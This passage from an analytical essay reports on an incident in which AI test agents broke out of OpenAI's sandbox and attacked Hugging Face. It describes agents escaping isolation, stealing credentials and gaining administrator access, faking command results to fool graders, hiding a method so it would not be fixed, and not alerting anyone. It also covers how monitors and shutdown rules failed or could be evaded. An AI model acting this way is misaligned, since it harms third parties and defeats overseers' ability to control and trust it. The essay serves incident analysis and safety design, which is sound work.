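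| 5 July: an alert follows the outage | Staff repair the store, and tests resume two days later | 6 days |

OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for these tests, so isolation was supposed to provide the safety margin. By 26 May, the isolation had failed during training, where agents that should have been alone and offline were communicating with one another and using the internet. Staff could have recognised this failure without a theory of AI.

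But nobody had put the evidence together. OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their staff fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests, much as T2 had adjusted its recipe after each overheated batch. At first, OpenAI saw even the break-in mainly as a security problem, according to its account in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It concluded only later that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, because the tasks were hard.

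The software store is a good example of what Perrow called interactive complexity. OpenAI had installed it partly to keep agents off the internet, by giving them an internal source of software. The agents used it to make contact with each other and to break out of the test.

OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have raised an alarm before the break-in had they been running on these tests.

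The agents could see what was happening better than anyone else, but none of them told a person. METR searched about 1,300 of their records and found only three to six agents that considered telling someone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one.

### Why the stop was late

More than eight days passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets, at 04:38 on 11 July, and the alert on 19 July. Staff then took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Noticing the problem therefore took about 97 per cent of the delay. A faster off switch would not have helped Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out six days before the alert.

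During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The alert had arrived at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, which may explain part of the delay.

OpenAI met some of the conditions described earlier for a working stop. The agents depended on computers it controlled, and it could end their runs. It failed the detection condition. It also came close to failing the independence condition, because agents with the monitoring tool's credentials might have been able to interfere with the tool.

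The attack had begun to fade before Hugging Face or OpenAI stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks some process outside the agents probably ended their runs.

Ending a run also did not undo what its agents had done. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Shutting down the agents also could not recover the private code they had already copied from Hugging Face.

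### Did the agents resist being stopped?

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were trying to complete their task. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents tried to deceive the automatic scoring program and often reasoned about getting around automatic security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

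Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scoring program. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". An agent determined to keep running would probably have refused. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access, one agent wrote that it would wait for the service to recover, and another posted on the board that its credential no longer worked.

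We can learn little from this evidence about how the agents would respond to a shutdown. METR searched the full set of records for 12 kinds of behaviour, but resistance to shutdown was not one of them. The period it examined also ended six days before OpenAI began stopping the tests, so we have no independent account of how the agents behaved when that happened.

What the agents did for their task could also make them harder to stop. At least 96 of the records METR examined contain faked command results, though all the fakes it found were small experiments. An agent that fakes its records to fool a scoring program could also mislead a safety monitor. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the records OpenAI gave METR. One agent also considered keeping a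 method off the board, partly because someone might repair the flaw it used. This fits Omohundro's argument, since a repair would have interfered with the agent's task.

According to METR, OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI has not published its exact instructions, as Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." LeCun's remark that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is therefore not quite right.

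A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Another paused because it concluded it should not harm Hugging Face, but carried on when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These objections provided some damping, but other agents could easily overcome it.

### A runaway with a fixed supply of agents

The agents' growing access was a runaway process in the strict sense. They used stolen credentials to reach more systems, where they found more credentials, and their successes drew more agents into the attack.

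The number of agents did not grow in this way. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes the agents launching more agents like themselves or obtaining the computing power to run them. The agents could recruit only from the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, each with a limited budget. The attack was therefore a runaway process, but OpenAI controlled the supply of agents. Without new runs, the attack would have ended when the budgets ran out.

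This is good evidence for the view that designers can control what they build. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, and by late June it knew enough to do so. Its later experiments also suggest that ordinary precautions work. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and controlling software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into the surrounding computers fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

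But OpenAI did not stop the tests in time to protect other companies and their customers. Stein's warning about delay fits the case well, because a working stop could not protect Hugging Face from an attack that OpenAI had not noticed. The attack also supports Perrow, since specialists testing their models' hacking ability did not foresee how a software store, impossible tasks and persistent agents would interact. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of extinction, because OpenAI regained control and had a chance to learn from the failure, as Barak expects with weaker systems.

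### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. It now requires monitors to read the models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

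On 27 June staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule requires a good reason to continue. They had already confirmed that the agents were using a message board, so the alert was not a false alarm. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as serious enough. If the tool had paged staff at once on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

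A reactor's automatic scram starts as soon as a measurement passes a fixed limit, without waiting for people to discuss it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, and they then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if this took the full hour, it would have been fast enough to limit the July attack, which took many hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. But a process that doubled every 10 minutes would be 64 times as large after an hour.

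A reactor's sensors can measure the neutrons that sustain the reaction, while OpenAI's monitors depend partly on what a model writes about its plans. In July the agents wrote openly about their cheating. If a later model wrote less about its plans, a monitor might miss the danger and fail to trigger a pause.

OpenAI can't leave every safeguard on during a test because it is measuring its models' most dangerous abilities. The engineers at EBR-II also bypassed safeguards for a test, but they kept one emergency shutdown armed. OpenAI could do the same by automatically ending a test whenever an agent reaches the internet. Ending a test because of a false alarm would usually be much less disruptive than shutting down a power station or a product with millions of users.

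OpenAI is also trying to build damping into the models by rewarding agents that recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI was still building the automatic shutdown, software that would end a test if paged staff did not respond. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. To be as independent as a reactor's scram, the software will have to run where the agents can't reach it, and its credentials will have to be kept out of the stores the agents broke into on 19 July.
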